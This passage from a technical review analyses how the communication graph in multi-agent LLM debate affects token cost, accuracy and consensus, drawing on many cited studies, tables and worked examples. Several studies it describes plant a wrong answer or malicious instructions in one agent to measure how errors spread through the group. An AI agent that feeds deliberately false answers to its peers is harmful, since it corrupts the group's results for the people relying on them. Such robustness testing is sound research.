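| GPT-4o-mini | 91.3 → 92.7 | 90.0 → 90.0 | 42.0 → 48.7 | 77–81% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.7 → 94.0 | 94.0 → 94.7 | 66.0 → 66.7 | 76–80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 → 94.7 | 96.0 → 91.3 | 62.7 → 60.7 | 68–77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.7 → 88.0 | 98.7 → 99.3 | 54.7 → 58.7 | 76–78% |

Accuracy at round 3 was higher in eight of the twelve comparisons, equal in one and lower in three. The one clear drop was for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, where stopping early lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 91.3%. That could be seven answers out of 150, so it calls for the same caution as the gains elsewhere, such as the four points on GPQA-Diamond with GPT-5.6 Luna. It is still a reason for designers to test a cutoff on the intended model and task. The choice of peers made little difference in full-length debates, where neither the ring nor the switching rule had a demonstrable advantage over random peers in any of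 the twelve cases.

The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the four models, probably do not show how it behaves when it reasons at length. On GSM8K, its debates used an average of 239 tokens per agent per round, including everything the agent read. That is too few to include long reasoning, unless the count omits reasoning tokens.

Wang and colleagues tested the short debate only with random peers, so it is also unclear whether a ring can stop as early. By round 3, an agent in a ring of eight has received information from at most four others, two on each side, compared with up to six if it sees two random peers per revision.

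Other methods may need more rounds. In Sun and colleagues' tests, CortexDebate's average score rose from 67.6% after the third revision to 69.4% after the fifth, while the fully connected debate reached 60.3% after the third and ended at 59.8%. Stopping after the third revision would have lowered CortexDebate's final score by 1.8 percentage points without lowering that of the fully connected debate.

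### Fewer links or fewer rounds?

Wang and colleagues' saving of 78% is so large partly because their debate ran for 14 rounds, while most of the other experiments used two to five. The table shows how length changes the comparison, using the earlier example of six agents with prompts of 150 tokens and answers of 100. It gives the total tokens per agent, input plus output, and the saving relative to the full-length, fully connected debate.

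| Original debate | Fully connected, full length | Ring, full length | Fully connected, stopped at round 3 | Ring, stopped at round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds | 2,500 | 1,600 (36%) | 1,750 (30%) | 1,150 (54%) |
| 14 rounds | 10,000 | 6,100 (39%) | 1,750 (83%) | 1,150 (89%) |
| 4 rounds, with 2,000 private reasoning tokens per turn | 10,500 | 9,600 (9%) | 7,750 (26%) | 7,150 (32%) |

In a four-round debate without long reasoning, changing to a ring saves slightly more tokens than dropping the last round. In a 14-round debate, stopping at round 3 saves about twice as many tokens as changing to a ring. When each agent writes long private reasoning, dropping one of four rounds saves almost three times as many tokens as changing to a ring, because the agents also write for one fewer round.

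A designer can both stop early and use a ring, but the combined saving is less than the sum of the two separate savings. If the four-round debate stops at round 3, the ring saves another 600 tokens per agent instead of 900, because agents read peer answers in one fewer revision.

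## Why can reading fewer answers help on some questions and hurt on others?

An agent that reads fewer of its peers' answers can miss a correction, but it can also avoid being misled by an error. Whether reading fewer answers helps or hurts depends largely on how many of the peers are right. A benchmark includes questions where it helps and questions where it hurts. These effects may offset each other, which would explain why Li and colleagues found almost the same average accuracy on a ring as on a fully connected graph.

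*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examines five-agent debates on MMLU-Pro, in which reading peers' reasoning corrected agents about as often as it misled them. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone or saw only its peers' final answers, but adopted a peer's answer once it also read their reasoning. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

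### The number of answers and the share that are right

Li and colleagues estimated Q(n, p), the probability that an agent answers correctly after reading n peer answers, of which a share p are correct. They put prepared solutions into the prompt, ran the agent 100 times and counted its correct answers. They varied n from 2 to 5, to match the degrees in their four graphs, and p from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points.

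On easier questions, where most peer answers are correct, the agent did better when it read more of them. On harder questions, where most are wrong, reading more made it much less likely to be right. By this account, a ring should help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

The estimate uses only three questions from GSM8K. A hundred runs are enough to estimate the probability on one question to within about 10 percentage points, but three questions are too few to tell how common the pattern is on GSM8K, let alone in other subjects. Li and colleagues don't explain how they handled impossible combinations, such as 25% of two answers. Q(n, p) describes one agent's next answer, not the group's vote.

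A simple calculation shows why the number of answers an agent reads might matter. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and each of six agents is independently right with the same probability in round 1. In round 2, as in the example with Mara's pens, every agent adopts the most common answer it sees, or keeps its own if there is a tie. The table gives the chance that an agent is right after round 2.

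| Chance of being right in round 1 | Ring | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

If half the questions on a benchmark are in the 70% row and half in the 30% row, agents on both graphs are right 50% of the time. The average would then hide a difference of five points in each direction. (Choi and colleagues use a different model, in which debate leaves expected correctness unchanged.)

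The number of peers who disagree with a real agent only weakly predicts whether it changes its answer. In *Herd Behavior* (2025), the correlation between the two was 0.15 to 0.25 on factual questions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) ran a much larger test of the same kind in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions and four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, read short answers from six invented peers, and answered again. Models abandoned a right answer in 62.9% of cases when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected a wrong answer in 51.5% of cases when all six were right.

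Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Their baseline is a mixed group of peers, which led models to abandon 15.6% of right answers and correct 32.7% of wrong ones. Compared with that baseline, models abandoned right answers 47.3 percentage points more often when their peers were unanimously wrong, and corrected wrong answers 18.8 points more often when their peers were unanimously right.

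But the right answer already had the most support in the mixed group, because three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. This makes the first increase larger and the second smaller. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that an answer alone may not help it solve them.

When their peers all gave the same wrong answer, Gemma-2-9B changed 18.4% of its right answers and Qwen2.5-7B changed 95.5%. A link that carries an error can therefore reduce accuracy far more for some models than for others.

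*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) compares an agent's answers with and without peers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The agent endorsed a false answer 14.2% of the time on its own, 9.0% after reading only correct answers from peers and 32.6% after reading only wrong ones. Wrong peers had the larger effect here too, although correct peers could not have helped much because the agent made few errors on its own.

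In a debate, peers also give reasons. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3.5-9B its peers' answers without the reasoning, then the reasoning without the final answers. The reasoning accounted for 69% of the two effects combined. Tests that show answers alone may therefore understate how far errors and corrections spread.

### Forcing one agent to be wrong or right

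Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how a single answer affects a whole group. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered MMLU questions on graphs ranging from a chain, the sparsest, to fully connected. The researchers made the graphs in between by removing links at random.

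For each graph, the researchers took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly and changed one agent's instructions to make it give a wrong answer. They also took 500 questions that the group had answered incorrectly and put the correct answer into one agent's prompt.

They used two measures. The Counterfactual Agent Propagation Effect (CAPE) of an agent is 1 if changing its output turns the group's final answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The Total Counterfactual Topology Effect (TCTE) averages this over all N agents, after dividing each agent's CAPE by the square root of its degree d:

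TCTE = (1/N) × Σ CAPEᵢ / √dᵢ.

Suppose that on a fully connected graph of six agents, an error by any one of three agents would change the final answer. Every agent has degree 5, so the TCTE for that question is 3 / (6 × √5), or about 0.22.

Errors spread most on the fully connected graph, and their TCTE was up to 19% lower on the chain. Correct answers spread least on the chain, and their TCTE was 10.5% higher on the fully connected graph. Accuracy was highest at moderate density. Shen and colleagues conclude that a moderately sparse graph stops enough errors while letting enough correct answers through. They argue that, ideally, accurate agents would have many links and error-prone agents would have few.

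### Does the conclusion follow?

The formula shrinks the scores of well-connected agents, so the published percentages do not show how much more often the group's answer changed on denser graphs. A changed answer counts as 0.45 on the fully connected graph, but as 0.71 for an agent in the middle of the chain and 1 for an agent at either end. If the percentages are relative changes in TCTE, the chain had 49% to 64% fewer successful errors and 43% to 60% fewer successful corrections than the fully connected graph. Density would then matter more than the published figures suggest, and the chain would block corrections almost as much as errors.

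The agents also take turns, unlike those in a standard debate. Each link runs one way, and an agent writes only after all the agents it reads have written. On the fully connected graph, the first agent reads nobody and the last reads five others. An error can spread along the whole chain in one round, but would take five revisions to do so in a simultaneous debate, so the results may not apply to the graphs that Li and colleagues tested.

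Shen and colleagues do not describe any repeat runs without a forced answer, so some of the changes may come from randomness in GPT-3.5's output. They also chose the questions separately for each graph, so differences between graphs could partly reflect different questions.

The forced errors themselves may be fairly realistic. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one of three agents received false information. Peers that disagreed with this agent adopted its answer no more often than an ordinary dissenter's. The misinformed agent spread more errors because it disagreed more often.

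The evidence for a best density of links is weaker than the evidence that links spread both errors and corrections. In the main accuracy comparison, with GPT-4o on 153 MMLU questions, a random graph scored 84.3%, the chain 83.0% and the fully connected graph 82.4%, so the random graph led the fully connected one by three questions.

Across six benchmarks, the random graph averaged 85.3%, the chain 84.5% and the fully connected graph 82.2%. Du and colleagues' standard debate is also fully connected, but its agents answer simultaneously, and it averaged 87.5%. Whether the agents take turns may therefore matter at least as much as how many links they have.

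### EIB-Learner

Shen and colleagues turned their conclusion into a method called EIB-Learner (Error-Insight Balanced Learner), which designs a graph for each question. It uses two graph neural networks, small models that represent each agent as numbers based on its role, the question and its neighbours' representations. One network works on a chain to model how errors are contained, and the other works on a fully connected graph to model how correct answers spread. Each network scores every pair of agents. EIB-Learner then combines the two sets of scores, weighting them to suit the question, and draws links at random with the resulting probabilities. Training uses 40 or 60 questions and favours graphs that lead to correct answers. With GPT-4o, EIB-Learner averaged 91.4% on the six benchmarks, compared with 90.0% for G-Designer, another method that learns a graph for each question, and 88.1%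 for AgentPrune. With nine GPT-3.5 agents on 1,000 MMLU questions, EIB-Learner scored 67.8% at about half the dollar cost of the fully connected graph, which scored 62.7%.

Another result conflicts with the causal analysis. When Shen and colleagues gave one agent malicious instructions, accuracy fell by 1.24% with EIB-Learner but by up to 11.8% on simple graphs such as the chain and the tree. Yet the chain had resisted errors best in the earlier experiment. This may be because an agent in a chain has few readers but is also the only connection between the agents on either side, so how much damage an unreliable agent does can depend on its position.

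### When copies of one model make the same mistake

The calculation with six agents assumed independent errors, but copies of one model often make the same mistake. If all six agents overlook the pens that Mara gives her sister, no peer answer contains the correction, so adding or removing links will not help.

When agents share only some of their errors, each extra answer adds less new evidence. Batra and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent voters. For n agents, it is

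n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. If ρ is 0.3, five peers are worth 2.3 independent voters and two peers are worth 1.5. An agent on the fully connected graph then reads two and a half times as many answers as an agent on the ring, but gets only about one and a half times as much independent evidence.

Debate also makes agents' errors more alike. Batra and colleagues compared three debating copies of a model with three copies that reconsidered their own answers in isolation for the same number of rounds. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, the three debaters' votes were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of revision, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for the isolated agents. In a separate comparison after three revisions, debate increased the share of questions with a wrong consensus by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage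 points. All these debates were fully connected, so the results don't show how much independence a ring would preserve.

Giving copies of a model different roles does not reliably separate their errors. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert checked whether evidence supported a claim. The correlation between the sceptic's errors and the advocate's ranged from 0.29 to 0.98 across six datasets. Some of this correlation may come from the debate itself, since the agents spoke in turn.

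Mixing different models can make errors more independent, but it also lets weaker models mislead a stronger one. In *SLMJury* (2026), where models judge whether answers are correct, Qwen3-4B scored 87.8% alone. The best mixed group, Qwen3-4B with two smaller models, scored 84.5%.

### Harm from long prompts

Every peer answer also lengthens the prompt, which can lower accuracy even when that answer is right. When messages are short, their content seems to cause most of the harm. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), one agent passes its answer to the next. The second agent changed a right answer to a wrong one 51 times, and in 49 of those cases it adopted the first agent's specific mistake. Qu and colleagues also tested models with six peers who all said they were unsure. The models changed 25.3% of their answers, a smaller share than with any combination of right and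 wrong peers in the main test.

With longer messages, the result depends on the model. *The Cost of Consensus* compared how groups of ten agents revised their GSM-Hard answers after reading nine peers' solutions, nine solutions to unrelated problems, or only their own previous answer. The table gives the accuracy of the group's vote in percent.

| Model | Peers' solutions | Unrelated solutions | Own answer only |
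|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |

Reading unrelated solutions did not lower Qwen's score, so prompt length alone probably does not explain why it did worse in the debate. Length could still have contributed, because the prompts with unrelated solutions were about 30% shorter. Ministral lost 17 points when it read unrelated solutions and another 10.6 when it read its peers' solutions instead. Most of its loss therefore did not depend on peers being wrong about the question. The prompts averaged only about 700 tokens, so they did not overflow the context window.

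A limit on answer length can increase the loss from debate. On MMLU-Hard, with at most 350 tokens per answer, 82.2% of Ministral's responses in the last round of debate contained no readable final answer, compared with 30.3% when the agents worked alone. When the limit rose to 1,024 tokens, the problem disappeared and the debate's deficit shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3.

Small context windows had a similar effect in the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues. Across 276 comparisons, debate first appeared to score 1.84 points lower than independent sampling. After they reran the affected debates with larger windows, the gap was 0.06 points.

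If long prompts are the problem, removing links should help most when the texts are long. This fits the results from Sun and colleagues, in which reading only neighbours' answers raised scores far more on LongBench, whose texts are long, than on their other benchmarks. *The Cost of Consensus* varied the number of peers only for Qwen, so it does not show whether fewer links would have helped Ministral.

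### What to expect on easy and hard questions

On an easy question, most agents are right in round 1, so the majority vote is already correct. Extra links should help the other agents correct themselves, but a fully connected graph can add little accuracy. Its main advantage is that the agents agree on the right answer sooner.

On a hard question where most agents favour the same wrong answer, extra links should draw the few correct agents toward it. A ring gives the correct agents more time to persuade the others with their reasoning, but the vote becomes right only if enough of the others change their answers. If every agent starts with the same wrong answer, the choice of graph should make almost no difference.

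*Minority Sentinel* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often the majority outvotes a correct agent. Three agents split two to one on 39.1% of 1,754 questions. The lone agent was right in about a quarter of these splits, or 10% of all questions. On up to 29% of all questions, the other two were right, so following them would have corrected the lone agent.

Results on individual benchmarks do not clearly follow the predicted pattern. In Choi and colleagues' arithmetic test, the majority answer among Qwen2.5-7B agents was almost always right before debate, so extra links should have helped or made no difference, yet the sparse graph did better. On formal logic, a much harder test for the model, the sparse graph did worse, though that may be due to chance. Long prompts or badly formatted answers could explain the arithmetic result, since both can cause errors even when most peers are right.

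A more direct test would group questions by how many agents were right in round 1, then compare the graphs within each group. Li and colleagues' design suits this well because it uses the same first answers on every graph.

To use the pattern, a designer would have to recognise hard questions without knowing the answers. Disagreement in round 1 is one sign of difficulty. But when copies of a model share a mistake, they agree from the start, so a hard question looks easy.

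## When does a sparse graph slow or prevent agreement on the right answer?

A sparse graph slows agreement when an answer has to pass through several agents before everyone has read it. It can also prevent agreement if agents with the same wrong answer are linked to each other and read few other agents. Wrong answers spread through the same links as right ones, so slow agreement does not in itself mean low accuracy. In the few experiments that measured both, the choice of model or the variety of first answers affected a group's final answer more than its graph did.

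### How long an answer takes to spread

To reach the farthest agent, an answer needs as many updates (rounds of revision) as the graph's diameter. That is one update on a fully connected graph, two on a star, and half the number of agents, rounded down, on a two-way ring.

| Agents | Fully connected | Star | Ring | Agents reached on the ring after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
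| 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 5 |

The last column counts the author of the answer and two agents on each side. A three-round debate has only two updates, so if only one agent in a ring of eight solves the problem in round 1, three of the eight will vote without having received any part of its solution, even indirectly.

These are minimum times, because an agent that reads a correct answer may reject it and not pass it on to the agents beyond it. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites a result from distributed computing theory that the number of rounds needed for agreement grows at least in proportion to the diameter, a limit that no choice of model or prompt can remove.

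Li and colleagues observed this delay in a star graph of different models. The weaker agents' average score on harmlessness labelling rose sharply after one update when GPT-3.5 was the hub, but more slowly when GPT-3.5 was at the edge.

### Distance without a change in density

Most comparisons of graphs change the distance between agents and the density of links together. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) changed only the distance. Each of 16 agents had three neighbours, and the 24 links were arranged in eight ways, so that the average distance between two agents ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 links.

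The agents, all copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, searched a 101-by-101 grid for the point with the highest payoff. The correct answer was a single point worth 100, but agents also earned something for other points. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose a point, learned its payoff and then read the full histories of its three neighbouring agents.

When the prompt told agents to choose their first point at random, each extra link in the average distance between agents lowered the average payoff over the whole game by 1.37 points. The difference between the most compact graph and the most spread-out one was about 2.3 points. Longer distances made the groups slower to find good points but had no detectable effect on their payoff in the final round.

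A debate of two to five rounds resembles the early part of this game, when distance still mattered. The searching agents saw the payoff of every point their neighbours had tried, so they knew which neighbour to copy. Choosing whom to copy is harder for debaters, who have to judge from the reasoning alone, so a good answer may not spread even when it has time.

When the agents were not told to start at random, they chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, and distance had no detectable effect even on the average payoff. Neighbours can't learn from one another when they have all tried the same point. Telling the agents to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, more than three times the difference between the best and worst graphs.

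Many of the same groups gathered around an inferior point. By round 15, agents with the default prompt typically chose points two or three cells from one another, but these groups had found a point worth at least 99 in only 25% to 54% of games, depending on the difficulty of the grid.

### How a ring can block a correct majority

An answer can also fail to spread no matter how many rounds the debate lasts. Suppose nine agents are connected in a ring, and each adopts the majority answer among its own and its two neighbors' answers. Five start with the correct answer (C) and four with a wrong one (W).

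| Round | Answers of agents 1 to 9 | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W W C W W C C C C | Correct, by five to four |
| 2 | W W W W W C C C C | Wrong, by five to four |
| 3 and later | W W W W W C C C C | Wrong, by five to four |

Only agent 3 changes its answer, because both its neighbours are wrong. After that, every agent has at least one neighbour that agrees with it, so none changes its answer again. On a fully connected graph, each agent would see five correct answers and four wrong ones, so all nine would be correct in round 2.

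Swapping the correct and wrong answers reverses the result. If agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 start with the correct answer and the other five with the wrong one, agent 3 switches to the correct answer, giving the ring a correct majority. The fully connected group would unanimously choose the wrong answer.

How often does this happen? There are 126 ways to place five correct and four wrong agents around the circle, with these outcomes:

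| Final result on the ring | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| The vote becomes wrong | 9 |
| All agents agree on the correct answer | 9 |
| The vote stays correct, but some agents stay wrong | 108 |

Under this rule, a ring nearly always prevents consensus but seldom overturns a correct majority. The nine harmful arrangements are all rotations of the one above. Swapping the right and wrong answers in these nine gives the cases in which the ring corrects a wrong majority.

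A long-distance link can keep the majority correct without producing consensus. Suppose agents 3 and 7 also read each other, and an agent keeps its own answer in a tie. Agent 3 now sees two correct answers, including its own, and two wrong ones, so it stays correct. No other agent changes its answer, and the vote remains correct by five to four. If the correct and wrong answers were swapped, the same link would preserve a wrong majority.

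### How real models depart from the majority rule

Language models do not follow a fixed majority rule. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told a model that it had previously answered yes or no to a question and that a certain percentage of its ten peers disagreed, then asked the question again. The questions asked for opinions on subjects such as green energy, so they had no correct answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash generally switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched at about 40% to 50%.

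Thresholds like these would change the nine-agent example. On the fully connected graph, a wrong agent sees five of its eight peers disagree, or 63%, and a correct agent sees four, or 50%. If every agent needed 70% of its peers to disagree before switching, none would switch, and the group would keep its correct majority but never reach consensus. On the ring, agent 3 sees both its peers disagree, so it would still switch and the majority vote would still become wrong.

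With a threshold of 45%, all nine agents on the fully connected graph would switch at once. The five correct agents would become wrong and the four wrong ones would become correct, and they would swap again in every later round. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert note that classical majority models can get stuck swapping like this when everyone updates simultaneously, and that they can also freeze on regular lattices, as the ring does above. To avoid the swapping, they have their agents update one at a time, unlike in a standard debate.

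Even a threshold is a simplification, because the chance of switching rises gradually with disagreement. Agents also sometimes move away from a peer's view. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how sure eight small open models were of a claim before and after they read a peer's confidence. When a model and its peer had clearly disagreed, the model moved further away from the peer in 5% to 24% of cases, depending on the model.

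In all of these tests, models saw only a percentage or a level of confidence, with no reasoning. Debaters also read their peers' solutions, which could break up the ring's frozen pattern. The majority rule shows what can go wrong if agents only count answers, so it probably overstates how often a real debate gets stuck.

### Agreement on tasks with correct answers

Li and colleagues counted the rounds before all agents gave the same answer. Agents needed more rounds on sparser graphs, both in reasoning tasks and in preference labelling. Li and colleagues call these rounds "effective" and consider the extra rounds a benefit because they give agents more time to discuss a problem. They compare this to the finding that a single model often does better when it reasons at greater length.

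In support of this view, they observed that agents were very unlikely to change their answer once all of them had given the same one. A fast consensus on a wrong answer is therefore hard to undo, and a sparse graph delays consensus.

More rounds of disagreement help only if agents use them to correct mistakes. The disagreement may instead last because an answer takes several rounds to travel around the ring. Accuracy in the same experiments did not rise steadily as the graphs became sparser, so longer debates did not reliably produce more correct answers. In the later 14-round tests by Wang and colleagues, accuracy levelled off by about round 3. The number of rounds also doesn't distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one.

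In Wang and colleagues' 2025 small-world experiment on GSM8K, consensus developed more smoothly on the small-world graph than on a plain ring or with links redrawn at random in every round. With random links, consensus fluctuated and sometimes declined as the debate continued.

Wang and colleagues describe the small-world graph as a stabiliser that stops errors from building up. But random links gave the best accuracy on several tasks, so smoother consensus did not mean more accurate answers. They show the difference in smoothness only as curves for one benchmark and do not quantify it.

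Wang and colleagues also suggest a way to place the long-distance links, though they don't test it in a debate. The software would measure each agent's uncertainty, for example by how much its answers vary in meaning across repeated attempts, then link the least certain agent to the most certain one. This should speed up agreement, but its effect on accuracy depends on whether the confident agent is right.

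Parks and Alharthi tried to predict agreement from the graph alone. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026), copies of Qwen2.5-7B had to update a number, a letter and a level over 12 steps according to fixed rules. The true state at each step is known, so this task too has a correct answer. The experiment compared three arrangements over 100 trials each:

- In the chain, a single agent performs each step and passes the result to the next.
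- In the star, four agents propose a result at each step and a judge combines them.
- In the mesh, four agents criticise one another's proposals and then vote.

This is a sequence of tasks rather than a debate about one question, so it is only indirect evidence about debates. The table gives the average change in disagreement per step, as a logarithm, and the total error in the number over the 12 steps. A negative change means the agents moved closer together.

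| Arrangement | Change in disagreement (± standard deviation) | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | +0.27 ± 0.08 | 2,094 |
| Mesh | −1.66 ± 42.25 | 1,241 |
| Star | −3.44 ± 2.40 | 1,184 |

Parks and Alharthi conclude that the chain does not reduce disagreement, while the star reaches consensus fastest because its judge forces the proposals into one result. They had predicted the mesh would be fastest, based on a standard measure of how quickly repeated averaging evens out differences on a graph.

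For the chain, Parks and Alharthi measure distance from the true number instead of disagreement, because only one agent works at each step. The chain's positive value means that errors grew by about 31% per step. For the mesh, results varied so much between trials that the average could easily have been positive.

The star's figure is also hard to interpret. The average depends only on the disagreement at the first and last steps, because the intermediate steps cancel out. A value of −3.44 would mean that disagreement fell to less than a trillionth of its original size. Presumably the agents ended in exact agreement and the software replaced zero with a tiny number. The choice of that number would then affect how quickly the star appears to reach agreement.

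The star and the mesh made similar errors, and both did much better than the chain. But they also used at least four agents per step, while the chain used one. Parks and Alharthi attribute the improvement to averaging, since random errors should shrink by half when four agents contribute. If that is right, a vote among four unconnected agents might have done as well.

### Agreement where no answer is correct

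Some studies measure agreement on tasks with no right answer. They can show whether a group coordinates, but not whether slower agreement reduces accuracy.

In the consensus task of *AGENTSNET*, all the agents must end with the same value, and either 0 or 1 is acceptable. They exchange written messages with their neighbours and can pass on what others have told them. Debaters usually pass on what they have heard only by adopting an answer or repeating an argument. The software allows one more round than twice the network's diameter, so that every message has time to cross the network and return.

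Eight of the ten models reached agreement in at least 85% of cases on networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash always reached agreement, while Llama 4 Scout did so in 67% of cases. The networks included small-world graphs, graphs with a few highly connected hubs, and graphs that link nearby points on a plane. All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

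Larger groups reached agreement much less often. Grötschla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 20 to 100 agents, and its success rate fell to near zero at 100. Networks with larger diameters were given more rounds, so the distance between agents cannot alone explain the drop. The scoring rule also becomes stricter as groups grow, because one dissenting agent makes the whole group fail. If each agent had an independent 97% chance of ending on the common value, a group of 16 would succeed 61% of the time and a group of 100 only 5%.

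The agents' messages suggest another cause. Across the benchmark's tasks, agents sometimes settled on a common strategy too late to carry it out, or followed different strategies without telling their neighbours. They also tended to accept what neighbours told them, including errors. In a debate, settling on a strategy late matters less than accepting errors, because every agent already knows that it should answer the question and read its peers' responses.

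Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found a case in which a sparse graph made agreement easier. They placed 100 copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash on ten networks and asked them whether their feelings about green energy were positive because of its financial benefits. In one set of runs, a random 80% of the agents began with yes and the other 20% with no. Each network had ten runs of up to 25 cycles. The table shows five of the ten networks.

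| Network | Diameter | Runs that reached consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 0% |
| Lattice, with links only to nearby agents | 6 | 100% |
| Tightly knit clusters | 7 | 0% |
| Strongest single go-between | 4 | 40% |
| Strongest go-betweens on average | 6 | 50% |

The fully connected group never reached consensus, while the lattice always did, in an average of 4.8 cycles. When the majority started with "no" and the minority with "yes", all ten networks reached consensus in every run, within about four or five cycles.

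A likely explanation is that agents switched less readily from no to yes than from yes to no. In the separate test with ten peers, an agent that had answered no to this question needed about 95% of its peers to disagree before it had an even chance of switching. An agent that had answered yes needed only 55%. On the fully connected graph, every agent in the no minority sees about 81% of its peers say yes, which is too few to give it an even chance of switching.

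On the lattice, each agent has only 19 neighbours, so the percentages giving each answer vary by chance. About one in ten of the agents that answer no should begin with at most one neighbour that agrees. These agents are likely to switch, which leaves others more isolated, and the change can spread. When the majority answers no, 81% of the other agents on the fully connected graph disagree with each yes agent. That is far above the yes agent's threshold, and the minority switches on any network.

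The lattice is much denser than a ring, and its agents received only percentages, so the result may not apply to debates. But it shows that a smaller diameter does not guarantee faster agreement. If models are less likely to abandon one answer than another, a graph that gives every agent the same view of the group can preserve disagreement. There is no correct answer for the process to favour.

### The case that the model matters more than the graph

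Dhayalkar goes further and argues that the graph hardly affects the opinions a group of language models ends up with. Classical theories of consensus assume that each agent moves to a weighted average of the opinions it sees. The final opinion is then a compromise between the starting ones, and the graph determines how quickly the group reaches it. Language models break this assumption because each has its own tendency to become more or less confident in a claim, whatever its peers think.

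Dhayalkar measured this with 15 true claims, 15 common misconceptions and 15 unsettled questions. An agent's state was the probability it assigned to a claim, read from the model's probabilities for the digits of its answer. The main group experiment ran 12 agents for eight rounds on a fully connected graph, a ring, a star or a small-world graph. It covered one true claim, two false ones and one unsettled one, with five random starts for each of eight models.

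On the false claims, changing the graph shifted a group's final confidence by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82. On every graph, groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents came to believe the claims and groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents rejected them. Their final confidence averaged 0.73 and 0.14, respectively.

Dhayalkar then simulated groups of 10,000 agents with a rule fitted to each model's measured behaviour. The graph's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the final average opinion. With the graph and starting opinions fixed, changing the wording of the messages, for example from neutral to assertive, moved the final average by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model. No language model took part in these simulations, so the results depend on the fitted rule.

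This result is limited evidence about debates because each agent encountered only one neighbour per round, even on the fully connected graph. The graph therefore determined which peers an agent might meet, but not how many it met per round. In a debate among 12 agents, each agent would read 11 answers per round on the fully connected graph and two on a ring, and the number of answers may matter more than their source.

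The agents also exchanged only levels of confidence, so they could not correct one another with arguments. The claim concerns their final opinion, not how long they take to reach it. He and colleagues likewise found that distance slowed the group on their search task without changing its final result.

A shift of 0.11 can also matter when a group is undecided. The Mistral-7B groups ended with an average confidence of 0.47 in the false claims, so a shift of 0.11 could move such a group past 0.5. The experiment gives good reason to choose the model before the graph, but it does not rule out that the graph can change a close vote.

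### How many extra rounds can a ring afford?

If the software stops a debate as soon as all agents agree, slower agreement uses more tokens. In the example of six agents, with a prompt of 150 tokens and answers of 100, each agent in a fully connected group that agrees in round 3 reads 3 × 150 + 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,450 tokens. On a ring, each agent reads only 1,200 tokens if the group agrees in round 4, but 1,550 if it agrees in round 5, which is more than in the fully connected group.

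| Counted per agent | Fully connected, 3 rounds | Ring, 3 rounds | Ring, 4 rounds | Ring, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens only | 1,450 | 850 | 1,200 | 1,550 |
| Input and answers | 1,750 | 1,150 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Input, answers and 2,000 private reasoning tokens per turn | 7,750 | 7,150 | 9,600 | 12,050 |
| Price without reasoning, in units of one input token | 2,950 | 2,350 | 3,200 | 4,050 |

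If the agents write only short answers, one extra round uses fewer tokens than the ring saves. The last row assumes that output costs five times as much as input, as with GPT-6 Astra. At that price, one extra round costs more than the ring saves. With long private reasoning, the extra round uses about four times as many tokens as the ring saves.

For input tokens, the limit follows from the earlier cost formula, with n agents, prompts of q tokens and answers of a tokens. If the fully connected group needs R rounds, the ring saves (n − 3)a tokens per agent in each of the R − 1 revisions, and every extra round costs it q + 2a. It therefore uses fewer input tokens as long as the number of extra rounds is below

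(n − 3)a(R − 1) / (q + 2a).

In the example, the limit is 3 × 100 × 2 / 350, or about 1.7 extra rounds, so the ring can run one extra round but not two. If the fully connected group agrees in round 2, the limit falls to 0.86 and the ring cannot run any extra rounds.

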